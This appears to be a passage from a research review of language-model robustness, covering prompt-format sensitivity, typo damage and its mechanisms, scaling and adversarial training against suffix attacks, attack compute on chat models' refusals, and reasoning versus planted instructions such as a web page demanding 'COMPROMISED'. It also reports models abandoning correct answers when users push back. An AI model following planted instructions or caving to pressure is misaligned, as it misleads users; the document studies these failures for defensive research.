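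$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big].$$

The first part measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the result on a question changes between its versions. An invented example with four questions shows how they work.

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average | Variance between versions |
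|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The variance of the four averages is 0.125, and the average of the last column is also 0.125, so the prompt accounts for half the total variance. Yet accuracy is 50% with every version. Hua and colleagues can therefore find stable accuracy while *Brittlebench* attributes about half the variance to the prompt in most open models and over a quarter in the commercial ones. The *Brittlebench* figures are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

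Tran reports a real case of the same effect. Swapping in easily confused words left several models' average accuracy on ARC-Challenge almost unchanged but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

*Brittlebench* ranked six open models and counted any change in the order, so the 63% is not the chance that two given models swap places. Six models form 15 pairs, and if each pair swapped independently, a chance of about 6% per pair would be enough to change the order 63% of the time. Several of the models were also nearly tied, so a small change could easily reorder them. In the main results without worked examples, Llama 3.1-8B scored 46.94%, Qwen3-4B 47.61% and Qwen3-8B 48.72%.

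Some changes affected the ranking of the six models more than others. Without worked examples, adding quotation marks or line breaks gave an average rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original order, about the same as moving one model three places. Adding extra spaces around punctuation gave about 0.91, closer to swapping two neighbouring models. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found only minor effects from settings such as replacing spaces with tabs.

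Rankings held up better on longer tasks. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) tested how well models fix software problems before and after changes that preserved meaning. After the changes, the models solved fewer problems in 13 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. But three of the four rankings stayed the same, and in the fourth, the only models that swapped places had started 0.2 points apart.

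## Typing errors and reasoning models

Attacks such as TextBugger search for the typos that do the most damage, but people make typos more or less at random. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, measured how much random typos harm language models and tried to explain why. (They are not the group behind *PromptRobust*.)

The study tested three kinds of change, at rates from 5% to 30% of the words. A *keyboard slip* replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("expkains"), and a *swap* exchanges two adjacent letters ("meltde"). *Filler* adds phrases such as "um" or "you know" without changing the original words. The main tests used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the four models' average accuracy, in percent, at the 10% rate.

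| Benchmark | Task | Guessing | No change | Keyboard slips | Swaps | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50 | 85.9 | 76.7 | 78.7 | 85.8 |
| PIQA | choosing the better of two ways to do something practical | 50 | 79.7 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 79.0 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the best of four continuations | 25 | 61.6 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 61.8 |
| GSM8K | grade-school math | near 0 | 68.6 | 55.7 | 44.4 | 68.2 |

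Qwen3.5-9B is typical. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.845 to 0.706 with keyboard slips and to 0.569 with swaps, but only to 0.840 with filler.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step math is the most vulnerable task. At the 10% rate, this holds only for swaps, since keyboard slips lower scores by more points on PIQA and HellaSwag than on GSM8K. At higher rates, GSM8K scores do fall the most, but they also have more room to fall. With keyboard slips in 30% of the words, the models scored 49% on PIQA, which is no better than guessing, and 19% on GSM8K.

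### How a typo changes the input

A typo can break a familiar token into unfamiliar pieces. For example, multilingual BERT's tokenizer splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". *TokSuite* (2025), which gives this example, reports that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that split words into small pieces.

In math problems, a swap can also turn 48 into 84. The tokens may look normal, but the problem now has a different answer, and the model is still graded against the old one. Zhu and colleagues looked at GSM8K problems that models had solved without typos. When a swap hit a number, the models got 77% of the problems wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. They interpret this as evidence that typos do most harm when they destroy information that appears only once. That is reasonable, but some of the "errors" are probably correct answers to the altered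 problem. This may also be why swaps did much more damage than keyboard slips on GSM8K but not on the other three benchmarks.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, avoided this problem by leaving numbers unchanged. Their program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors in 12 languages. It picks long words more often than short ones, never changes a word's first letter, and swaps only letters that a touch typist would type with different hands. Math accuracy still fell, so damaged numbers can't be the only reason typos lower it. For instance, with typos in 40% of the words, the accuracy of Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33%.

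Realistic typos did less harm than typos that ignored the keyboard layout. With typos in 70% of the words, Gemma-3-4B scored 38.8% on math problems with MulTypo's realistic typos and 12.0% with the other kind. On the other four tasks, the gap was at most 6 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they have seen similar ones in pretraining. Another possible explanation is that the less realistic typos changed numbers as well as words.

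### Testing the explanation

Zhu and colleagues propose that a typo does harm in two ways. It replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar ones, and these unfamiliar tokens draw the model's attention away from useful words, an effect they call *attention diversion*.

Typing errors shifted attention to the misspelt tokens. With keyboard slips in 10% of the words, these tokens received 7.7% of the attention in Llama-3.1-8B and 24.1% in Qwen3.5-9B. But Qwen lost less accuracy on GSM8K than Llama (14 points against 18), even though its misspelt tokens received three times as much of the attention. The paper's illustration is far from typical: misspelt tokens receive 67% of the attention in some middle layers, and the model answers 4 instead of 14.

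Split words also make a prompt longer. To rule out length as the cause, the researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems, each in five versions. One version added neutral words to make the prompt as long as those with typos. The fragmentation score measures how many new tokens a change introduces.

| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4% |
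| Filler | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard slips | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swaps | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

This shows that a few extra tokens do little harm, but not that split words do more. Keyboard slips scored 2 points below neutral padding, or 10 answers out of 500, and the sampling error on that difference could be as large as 3 points. Swaps split words as much as keyboard slips but scored 2 points above padding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the swap result doesn't fit, and rely instead on a regression over 4,160 answers, in which fragmentation predicted errors better than added length did. However, the regression pools all four typo rates, and a prompt with more fragments usually has more typos, so the regression can't separate the effect of splitting words from the effect of wrong letters.

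The drop in score also varies widely within the paper. With the same model, benchmark and typo rate, keyboard slips lowered the score by 5 points in this experiment, 18 in the main results and 38 in another test with 100 problems. That range is too wide to be due to chance. Some of the experiments used different prompts and problems, and one used a different program to insert the typos.

Another control suggests that fragmentation alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. Character confusions typical of scanned text, such as "0" for "O", split words more than swaps did, but Llama-3.3-70B still scored 91% on GSM8K with them, compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues infer that fragments cause errors only when the model has rarely seen them. Scrambled numbers would also explain why swaps lowered accuracy the most.

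### Restoring attention, tokens or both

In the most ambitious test, Zhu and colleagues tried to repair the damage inside the model. They ran each model on a clean problem and saved the token embeddings and the raw scores from which the model calculates its attention. They then ran the model on the same problem with swaps in 10% of the words, and replaced the attention scores, the embeddings, or both with the clean ones. The misspelt version has more tokens, so a program matched each of its positions to one in the clean version.

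The table shows the results as answers out of 100.

| Model | Lost to swaps | Clean attention only | Clean embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −14 | +19 | +24 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −6 | +6 | +13 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −13 | −6 | +10 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −23 | +3 | −7 |

Restoring attention alone made all four models worse, three of them significantly. Zhu and colleagues explain that even when attention goes to the right position, the token there is still wrong. Repairing both kinds of damage recovered about half or more of the loss in three models, and they conclude that the two are inseparable.

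The results show that correcting the attention pattern alone cannot fix typos. They are weaker evidence about how typos cause errors, because the repair itself does some damage. Giving the model the exact clean tokens restores all the lost accuracy, because the input is then just the clean prompt. Restoring both parts inside the longer, misspelt sequence recovered much less, and Qwen ended up worse than before. Imperfect matching of positions could therefore account for some of the harm from restoring attention alone. Clean embeddings also restore the original numbers, so part of the recovery may be unrelated to unfamiliar fragments.

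Some failures can be explained without a theory of attention. When *Brittlebench* altered the words in programming tasks, the share of tasks solved by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied the altered words into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number", and the code no longer ran.

### Unusual splits without typos

Changing how text is split while leaving every letter in place is a cleaner test of tokenization. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models correctly spelled text split into single characters. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B lost between 3.5 and 7.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B between 2.3 and 9.1, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost more than 30 on each.

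Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-9B, and typos in one word out of ten lowered its PIQA score by 17 to 20 points. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is rough, but splitting every word harms Gemma's performance so little that the wrong letters themselves must cause much of the damage.

To see how the models cope, Yang and colleagues also checked at each layer whether the original word was among the five vocabulary entries closest to the model's internal state. In Gemma, about 96% of the words were recovered this way, mostly in the early layers. Blocking attention between letters of the same word in those layers reduced both the number of recovered words and the accuracy, so attention to fragments partly serves to recover the original word. This fits another finding by Zhu and colleagues, that turning down attention to unusual tokens lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by up to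 31 points. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) likewise finds that attention in the first layer does far more to join the halves of a split word than to connect two ordinary words.

The repair isn't perfect. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B models could repeat words split in unusual ways but did no better than chance at judging whether those words were misspelled. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that models were more sensitive to unusual splits in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

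Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared unusual splits with typos. They followed OLMo-2-7B through pretraining and measured how far each change moved the model's internal state at the end of a prompt. Both effects shrank during training in every layer they show except the last, where they grew. Nobody had trained the model on unusual splits, so it must have learned to handle them from ordinary text.

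Comparisons between layers need care, though. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, traced six kinds of change through GPT-2 and found that typos and random characters altered the internal states most. But when a typo adds a token, all later tokens shift position, so the comparison is between the states for different words. Chan and colleagues warn that their figures mix this mismatch with real changes in the model's internal states.

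*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) has a related problem, because its method can't separate attention heads that repair typos from heads that typos damage. Its "typo neurons" may not be specific to typos either. Switching them off in Llama 3.2 1B lowered the score from 0.69 to 0.46 on misspelt text, but also from 1.00 to 0.73 on clean text.

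The most direct evidence that tokenization matters comes from a model that reads characters. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) trained the character-level model CANINE and three ordinary models in the same way to judge how similar sentences are. With character noise, CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance, and the others kept 53% on average. With word-level noise, all four kept 85 to 90%. By these figures, tokenization accounts for 17 of the 47 points that the ordinary models lost to character noise, or roughly a third. But the comparison included only one character-level model, so other features of its design could explain part of the 17-point difference.

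### Does reasoning make typos worse?

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, using 100 questions from each of the four benchmarks. Keyboard slips lowered average accuracy by 9.3 percentage points without reasoning (from 90.8% to 81.5%) and by 14.7 points with high reasoning (from 90.5% to 75.8%). They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage. The table gives the losses in percentage points, and a minus sign means that accuracy rose.

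| Benchmark | Slips, reasoning off | Slips, reasoning on | Swaps, reasoning off | Swaps, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |

Over 400 questions, the extra loss with reasoning comes to 22 answers, or 5.5 points. If the four average scores were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

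$$\sqrt{\frac{0.908\times0.092+0.815\times0.185+0.905\times0.095+0.758\times0.242}{400}}\approx 0.035,$$

which gives a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 12.5 points. Asking the same questions each time makes the true error smaller. In a favourable case, where typos never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the standard error would be about 2.3 points and the interval would run from 1 to 10. So the result is somewhere around the border of statistical significance.

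The gap also depends heavily on HellaSwag, which supplies 17 of the 22 answers. Without that benchmark, it shrinks to 1.7 points. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, a task where a long chain of reasoning seems unlikely to go wrong. On PIQA, reasoning reduced the damage from typing errors.

The same paper's results for GPT-4o don't show the effect with keyboard slips, which cost the model an average of 5.25 points whether it answered directly or wrote out its reasoning first. With swaps, it lost 2.75 points answering directly and 5.25 with reasoning. These samples are just as small. GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K when answering directly rose from 42% to 50% with keyboard slips, probably by luck.

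Much larger samples suggest instead that reasoning helps slightly. *Brittlebench* tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 83,870 questions, some of them with typos, missing common words or extra spaces. The changes lowered its score by 2.79 points when it answered directly and by 2.38 when it wrote out its reasoning, a difference of 0.41 points. A small benefit also fits *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025), which proves, under its assumptions, that more reasoning steps weaken the effect of a changed input but never remove it.

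*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) gives some support to Zhu and colleagues. It found that reasoning models were less robust than other models in most of its tasks, which require a model to use software tools. The reasoning models often invented explanations that made the noise seem sensible. But the benchmark covers many kinds of noise besides typos, including faulty output from the tools, and misleading information gives a model more to explain away than a misspelt word does.

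Together, these studies show that reasoning doesn't protect a model from typos, but they don't establish that it makes their effects worse. Repeating the GPT-5.4 test with 1,000 questions per benchmark, the number used for the open models, would probably show whether it does for that model.

GPT-5.4 is the newest leading model in any of these tests, and no comparable results for its successors seem to have appeared. *Brittlebench* inserts typos much more densely than Zhu and colleagues did at the 10% rate, and these typos lowered scores by an average of 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

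Larger open models usually lose less performance to typos. Zhao and colleagues found that when 10% of the words had typos, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, lost 3.7%. The OLMo models showed a similar trend, but the Qwen models did not. Models of the same size can also differ widely. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), typos lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B by only 1.3 points and that of the older Qwen2-7B by nearly nine times as much, although Qwen2-7B was the most accurate of all 41 models on clean text.

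### Spelling correction, noisy training and bytes

The obvious remedy is to correct the spelling before giving the text to the model. Zhu and colleagues tested this and two other remedies with Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. The first row of the table shows how many correct answers were lost because of typos, and the other rows show how many each remedy regained or lost.

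| | BoolQ, slips | BoolQ, swaps | GSM8K, slips | GSM8K, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost to typos | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Prompt that allows for noise | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Model rewrites the text first | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |

The spelling checker's effects are too small to distinguish from chance. Rewriting the prompts reduced accuracy on BoolQ to 13% or less. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the rewritten prompts must often have failed to produce a usable answer. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the rewriter, accuracy on BoolQ with keyboard slips recovered from 72% to 80%, but accuracy in the other three conditions didn't change.

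A purpose-built spelling corrector did no better. It was fairly good at finding misspelt words, but it restored the original word only 67 to 70% of the time and wrongly changed other words. Zhu and colleagues argue that a wrong correction can be worse than a typo because it looks like a normal word. Spelling checkers also can't detect swapped digits, such as 48 typed as 84.

A different approach is to detect inputs with typos and have the model reason more carefully about them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this improved accuracy on text with errors in the letters that make up each Korean syllable block. The experiments used models with 2.4 to 7.8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about GPT-5.4, but they are another reason to doubt that reasoning generally worsens the effect of typos.

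Training on noisy text works better than correction. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) fine-tuned several versions of Llama-3.2 3B on HellaSwag questions with added noise. The ordinary version's robustness score rose from 59.68 to 68.72. The best version that reads *bytes*, the units in which computers store characters, reached 69.93, so most of the improvement came from the training.

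Using bytes made a bigger difference when the noise was spaces between all the letters of a word. On that noise, the ordinary model still scored 46.59 after ten passes through the training data, while the byte-level model improved from 48.78 to 56.07. Fine-tuning can also vary how text is split into tokens, without adding any typos. In the study of unusual splits across languages, models fine-tuned this way on English alone also became more robust in other languages.

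Byte-level models avoid broken tokens but process much longer sequences. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that they consistently struggle to match ordinary models in training efficiency and performance on later tasks. For most developers, adding typos to the training data takes less compute than training a byte-level model.

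## Model size and computing power

Larger models usually lose less accuracy to typos, but typos are random, whereas an attacker can keep searching until an attack works. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a larger model helps against such an attacker, and how much the attacker gains from more computing power. An earlier 2024 version was titled *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*. A 2025 revision added newer models and changed one of the main conclusions.

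Most of the results come from ten Pythia models, which have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters as classifiers. Their developers pretrained them all in the same way on the same text, so they differ little except in size. The revised version adds Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to six binary classification tasks. The table gives the lowest accuracy across training runs for the smallest and largest Pythia models, before any attack.

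| Task | What the model decides | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Helpful | which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless | which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| PasswordMatch | whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% |
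| WordLength | which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The Helpful results are weak evidence about robustness. If a model with 61% accuracy answers some questions reliably and the rest at random, nearly two thirds of its correct answers are due to chance, and almost any perturbation could change them.

All three attacks add a short string to the end of the text and leave the rest unchanged. One tries random tokens, one uses the kind of gradient search used to find universal triggers, and one builds the string from a small language model's predictions.

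### A common unit for attack and defence

To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues count *FLOPs*, the arithmetic operations that each side's computers perform. Running a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 2ND operations, and computing gradients takes another 4ND, so training costs about 6ND. The Pythia models each trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives

$$C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 6N \times 3\times10^{11} = 1.8\times10^{12}\,N.$$

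For the largest model that is about 2 × 10²² operations. An attack that costs a ten-millionth as much takes 2 × 10¹⁵.

The compute needed for each attack step also grows in proportion to N. A given number of steps therefore uses about the same share of pretraining compute at every size, although it takes about 1,500 times more compute on the largest Pythia model than on the smallest. Howe and colleagues mostly report this share, because larger models are more valuable to both attackers and defenders.

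### Size alone is an unreliable defence

On IMDB, ten steps of the gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted the attack somewhat better on Harmless but not on Spam.

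Even the IMDB result depends on how long the attacker searches. With enough steps, the attack's success rate approached 100%, so Howe and colleagues chose the number of steps for each task to avoid having all the rates near 0% or 100%.

Another task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refuse harmful requests. On this task, larger models were steadily harder to attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models, unlike the classifiers, had already received safety training.

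### What a doubling of attack effort buys

Attack effort had a much more regular effect than model size. If p is the attack's success rate and C is the computing power it uses, the results lie close to a straight line on these scales:

$$\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p} = a\log_{10} C + b.$$

The fraction p/(1−p) is the *odds* of success, so a success rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The equation implies that doubling C multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. The success rate grows roughly as Cᵃ while success is rare, and the failure rate shrinks as C⁻ᵃ once success is common.

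For the gradient attack, the slope a was roughly 1.0 to 1.8 on Spam and 1.0 to 2.5 on IMDB, depending on the model. It was only about 0.15 to 0.3 for random tokens on Spam. The next table shows the equation's results for attacks that start with a 10% success rate.

| Computing power | Slope 0.2 | Slope 1.0 | Slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 times | 11% | 18% | 24% |
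| 4 times | 13% | 31% | 47% |
| 8 times | 14% | 47% | 72% |
| 16 times | 16% | 64% | 88% |

With a slope of 1.5, the first doubling multiplies the odds by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, which turns 1 to 9 into roughly 1 to 3.2. An attacker who searches well can succeed with fairly little extra computing power, while one who only guesses gains little from it.

In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the study, co-author Gleave (2024) said that larger models also have shallower slopes on Spam and Harmless, so attackers gain less from each doubling. The revised paper's fits support this claim better for other tasks. On IMDB, the slope fell by 0.42 for every tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 78% of the variation in slopes. On Spam, the slope fell by 0.08 and size explained 9%. On Harmless, size explained 18%.

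### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist the gradient attack. Their method used altered texts, whereas FreeLB perturbs embeddings. In each round they attacked some of the training examples, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. They increased the attack from 8 steps in the early rounds to 64 by the end.

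In the earlier version of the study, a 12-step attack fooled all but one of the Spam classifiers more than half the time before this training. After five rounds of training, the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model and at most 1% of the time against the three largest. Accuracy on clean text did not fall, whereas certified training had lowered it by eight points on IMDB.

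Adversarial training also takes far less computing power than building a larger model. For some IMDB classifiers, it cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 2% while using less than 2% of the computing power needed for pretraining. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example took more computing power to process, so they used more in total.

A defence has to work against attacks that the developer did not train on, and the researchers tried three:

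- **A longer search.** Models trained against at most 64 steps also became more robust to 128 steps, whatever their size.
- **A different search.** Training on random tokens gave little protection against the gradient attack, which still fooled nearly every model more than half the time. Random tokens are also a much weaker attack, so it is unclear whether the difference in kind or in strength was to blame.
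- **A different place.** When the string came nine tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept improving as training continued. Some of the smallest stopped improving, and one got worse.

BiDAF had failed a similar test when Jia and Liang moved their distractor. Larger models seem to learn something more general than ignoring the end of the text. But they were still vulnerable on harder tasks such as Harmless, where the moved string fooled the Pythia models about 70% of the time or more in the early rounds of training.

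### Which side gains when both spend more?

If a developer doubles the computing power used for adversarial training and an attacker must also double theirs to keep the same success rate, neither side gains an advantage. Howe and colleagues plot the two amounts on logarithmic scales, where this balance is a line with a slope of 1. If the slope were 0.5, an attacker would need only 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as much computing power each time the developer doubled theirs.

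The earlier version found that attackers had an advantage on IMDB, but that attack and defense were roughly balanced for the smaller models on Spam. Gleave accordingly said in a talk that developers could double the computing power an attacker needs by doubling their own. The revised version, which used a target success rate of 2% instead of 5%, found a slope below 1 for every model studied, which favors attackers.

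The revision's findings on model size are more hopeful. When the relative amount of compute used for defence was held constant, attackers had to use a larger share of pretraining compute against larger models. Howe and colleagues therefore suggest that defenders might eventually gain the advantage. This extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters to much larger ones, so it justifies running the experiment at greater scale but is not a reliable forecast.

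In absolute terms, the attacker uses far less compute than the developer. On Spam, adversarial training took between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining, while attacking one email took between a hundred-millionth and a millionth, or roughly 10,000 times less. But the developer trains once and protects every input, while the attacker needs more compute for each email, and at a 2% success rate only one email in 50 gets through. By this rough estimate, an attacker would use as much compute as the developer after attacking 10,000 emails, of which about 200 would succeed. That is a poor result for a spammer, but it may be plenty for someone who needs only one success.

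### Cheap attacks and expensive ones

Most studies report the attack success rate (ASR) after a fixed number of attempts. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out that if an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth, both have an ASR of 100% after ten attempts. An attempt can also take far more computing power with one method than with another. They instead plot the ASR against the computing power used so far and record the average amount needed to reach 50%.

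Their tests cover whether chat models refuse harmful requests, not how well models classify text. The table compares three sizes of Qwen2.5 under three attacks, with computation measured in TFLOPs (trillions of operations).

| Attack | Cost, 0.5B | Cost, 3B | Cost, 7B | ASR after ten attempts, 0.5B → 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 99% → 73% |
| Uses a second language model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 99% → 97% |
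| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 99% → 94% |

Increasing the model's size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computing power needed for the gradient attack by 20, but for the template attack by only 2.8. The larger model therefore offers little protection in practice, because an attacker can use the template attack. Looking only at the gradient attack's success rate would make the larger model seem much safer, while the template attack's success rate alone would not show that the attack needed nearly three times as much computing power.

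Much of the 20-fold increase in the computation needed for an attack comes from running a larger model. The larger model has 14 times as many parameters, which could account for a 14-fold increase even if it were no more resistant to attack. That leaves a factor of about 1.4 for greater resistance, or somewhat more if part of the computation does not depend on the target model's size.

Part of the total computation is fixed, because it includes a separate model with 8 billion parameters that judges each response. This makes the relative increase smaller for attacks that need little computation. The size of the fixed part is unclear. The paper gives the judge's input as about 2,000 tokens, which would take 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2,000 operations, or 32 TFLOPs, for a single judgement. That is more than some of the totals in the table, so the absolute figures are less trustworthy than the general pattern.

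Attackers may also avoid the computation needed to search on a large target model by searching on a surrogate model instead. In one test, attacks transferred from a surrogate succeeded 15% of the time against a model with 8 billion parameters.

Results from a single attack can be misleading because a model can become more resistant to one attack while becoming more vulnerable to another. Extra safety training lowered the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 98% to 75% for the attack that uses a second model, but raised it from 36% to 67% for the gradient attack.

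### More reasoning at answer time

Developers can also use computing power when a model answers, by letting it reason for longer. Unlike adversarial training, this approach doesn't require some idea of which attacks to expect. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested it in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini without any adversarial training for the tasks.

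In the math tests, the prompt included an instruction to ignore a marked span of text, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or seven times the correct answer. In a question-answering test, the model received a web page containing the correct answer and planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED".

In many of these tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. In some, it rose at first, perhaps because a model also needs some computing power to work out what the attacker wants. More reasoning did not reliably help with requests where human judges disagreed about whether a response broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that more reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule in unfamiliar situations, but can't make up for a vague rule.

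These success rates count an attack as successful only when the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. If the attacker wanted 42 and the model became confused and answered 57, it would count as having resisted, so a rate near zero does not guarantee correct answers. It is also uncertain whether short reasoning causes attacks to succeed. The plots have gaps where too few responses used a given amount of computing power, which suggests that the researchers grouped responses by how much reasoning the model actually did. A model that obeys an instruction to answer 42 does not need to solve the problem, so a successful attack could itself cause short reasoning.

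Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, avoided the second problem by directly controlling how long 12 open models reasoned. Their program cut the reasoning off at a set number of tokens, or added "Wait" if a model stopped too early. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of irrelevant planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. This supports the original finding, but stopping a reasoning model after 100 tokens probably harms its performance, and part of the gain may come from undoing that harm. As in the earlier study, refusals of harmful requests did not clearly improve.

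Wu and colleagues' main objection is that longer reasoning can hurt if attackers can read it. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning itself contained the unwanted content, whatever the final answer. By that measure, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. If every token has at least a probability p of containing such content, the chance that it appears somewhere in L tokens is at least

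$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With p = 0.0001, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The result matters when the reasoning might reveal a secret, but much less when the attacker wants to change the final answer. Wu and colleagues caution that the practical risk depends on the attacker's goal. For classification and question answering, the relevant results are those for final answers, which favour longer reasoning.

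Longer reasoning may help mostly when the original information is still in the input. A planted instruction leaves the math problem intact, so a model that recognizes the instruction can still find the answer. A typo that turns 48 into 84 removes the original number, which may be one reason reasoning gave GPT-5.4 no clear protection against typos. The same limit appears with images, where *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found no benefit from more reasoning about image descriptions written by a model that the attack had already fooled.

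### Holding an answer under pressure

A user can also challenge a correct answer without changing the question. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects. After each correct answer, the model received eight challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure?", an insult, a claim that most people disagree, or a suggested wrong answer. The paper's counts imply 700 questions. The last column below, also calculated from those counts, shows the share of correctly answered questions on which the model never changed to a wrong answer.

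| Model | Correct at first | Average accuracy when challenged | Never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.7% | 98.5% | 95% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 93% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92.4% | 97.1% | 86% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91.4% | 96.5% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 87% |
| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 80% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 78.1% | 91.3% | – |
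| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 60% |
| Claude-4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 48% |

Li, Krishnan and Padman report that eight of the nine other models were significantly more consistent than GPT-4o, with Claude-4.5 the exception. They measured consistency with a score that penalizes early changes more than late ones, and DeepSeek-R1's result was barely significant (p = 0.046). Seven of the nine had higher average accuracy than GPT-4o.

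The comparison does not show that reasoning was the cause, because most of these models are also newer than GPT-4o and nobody tested them with reasoning turned off. Each model faced challenges only on questions it had answered correctly. Claude-4.5 answered the most correctly, probably including harder questions on which its confidence was lower. This can't explain much of its low score, though, since Grok-4.1 answered nearly as many correctly and kept far more of those answers when challenged.

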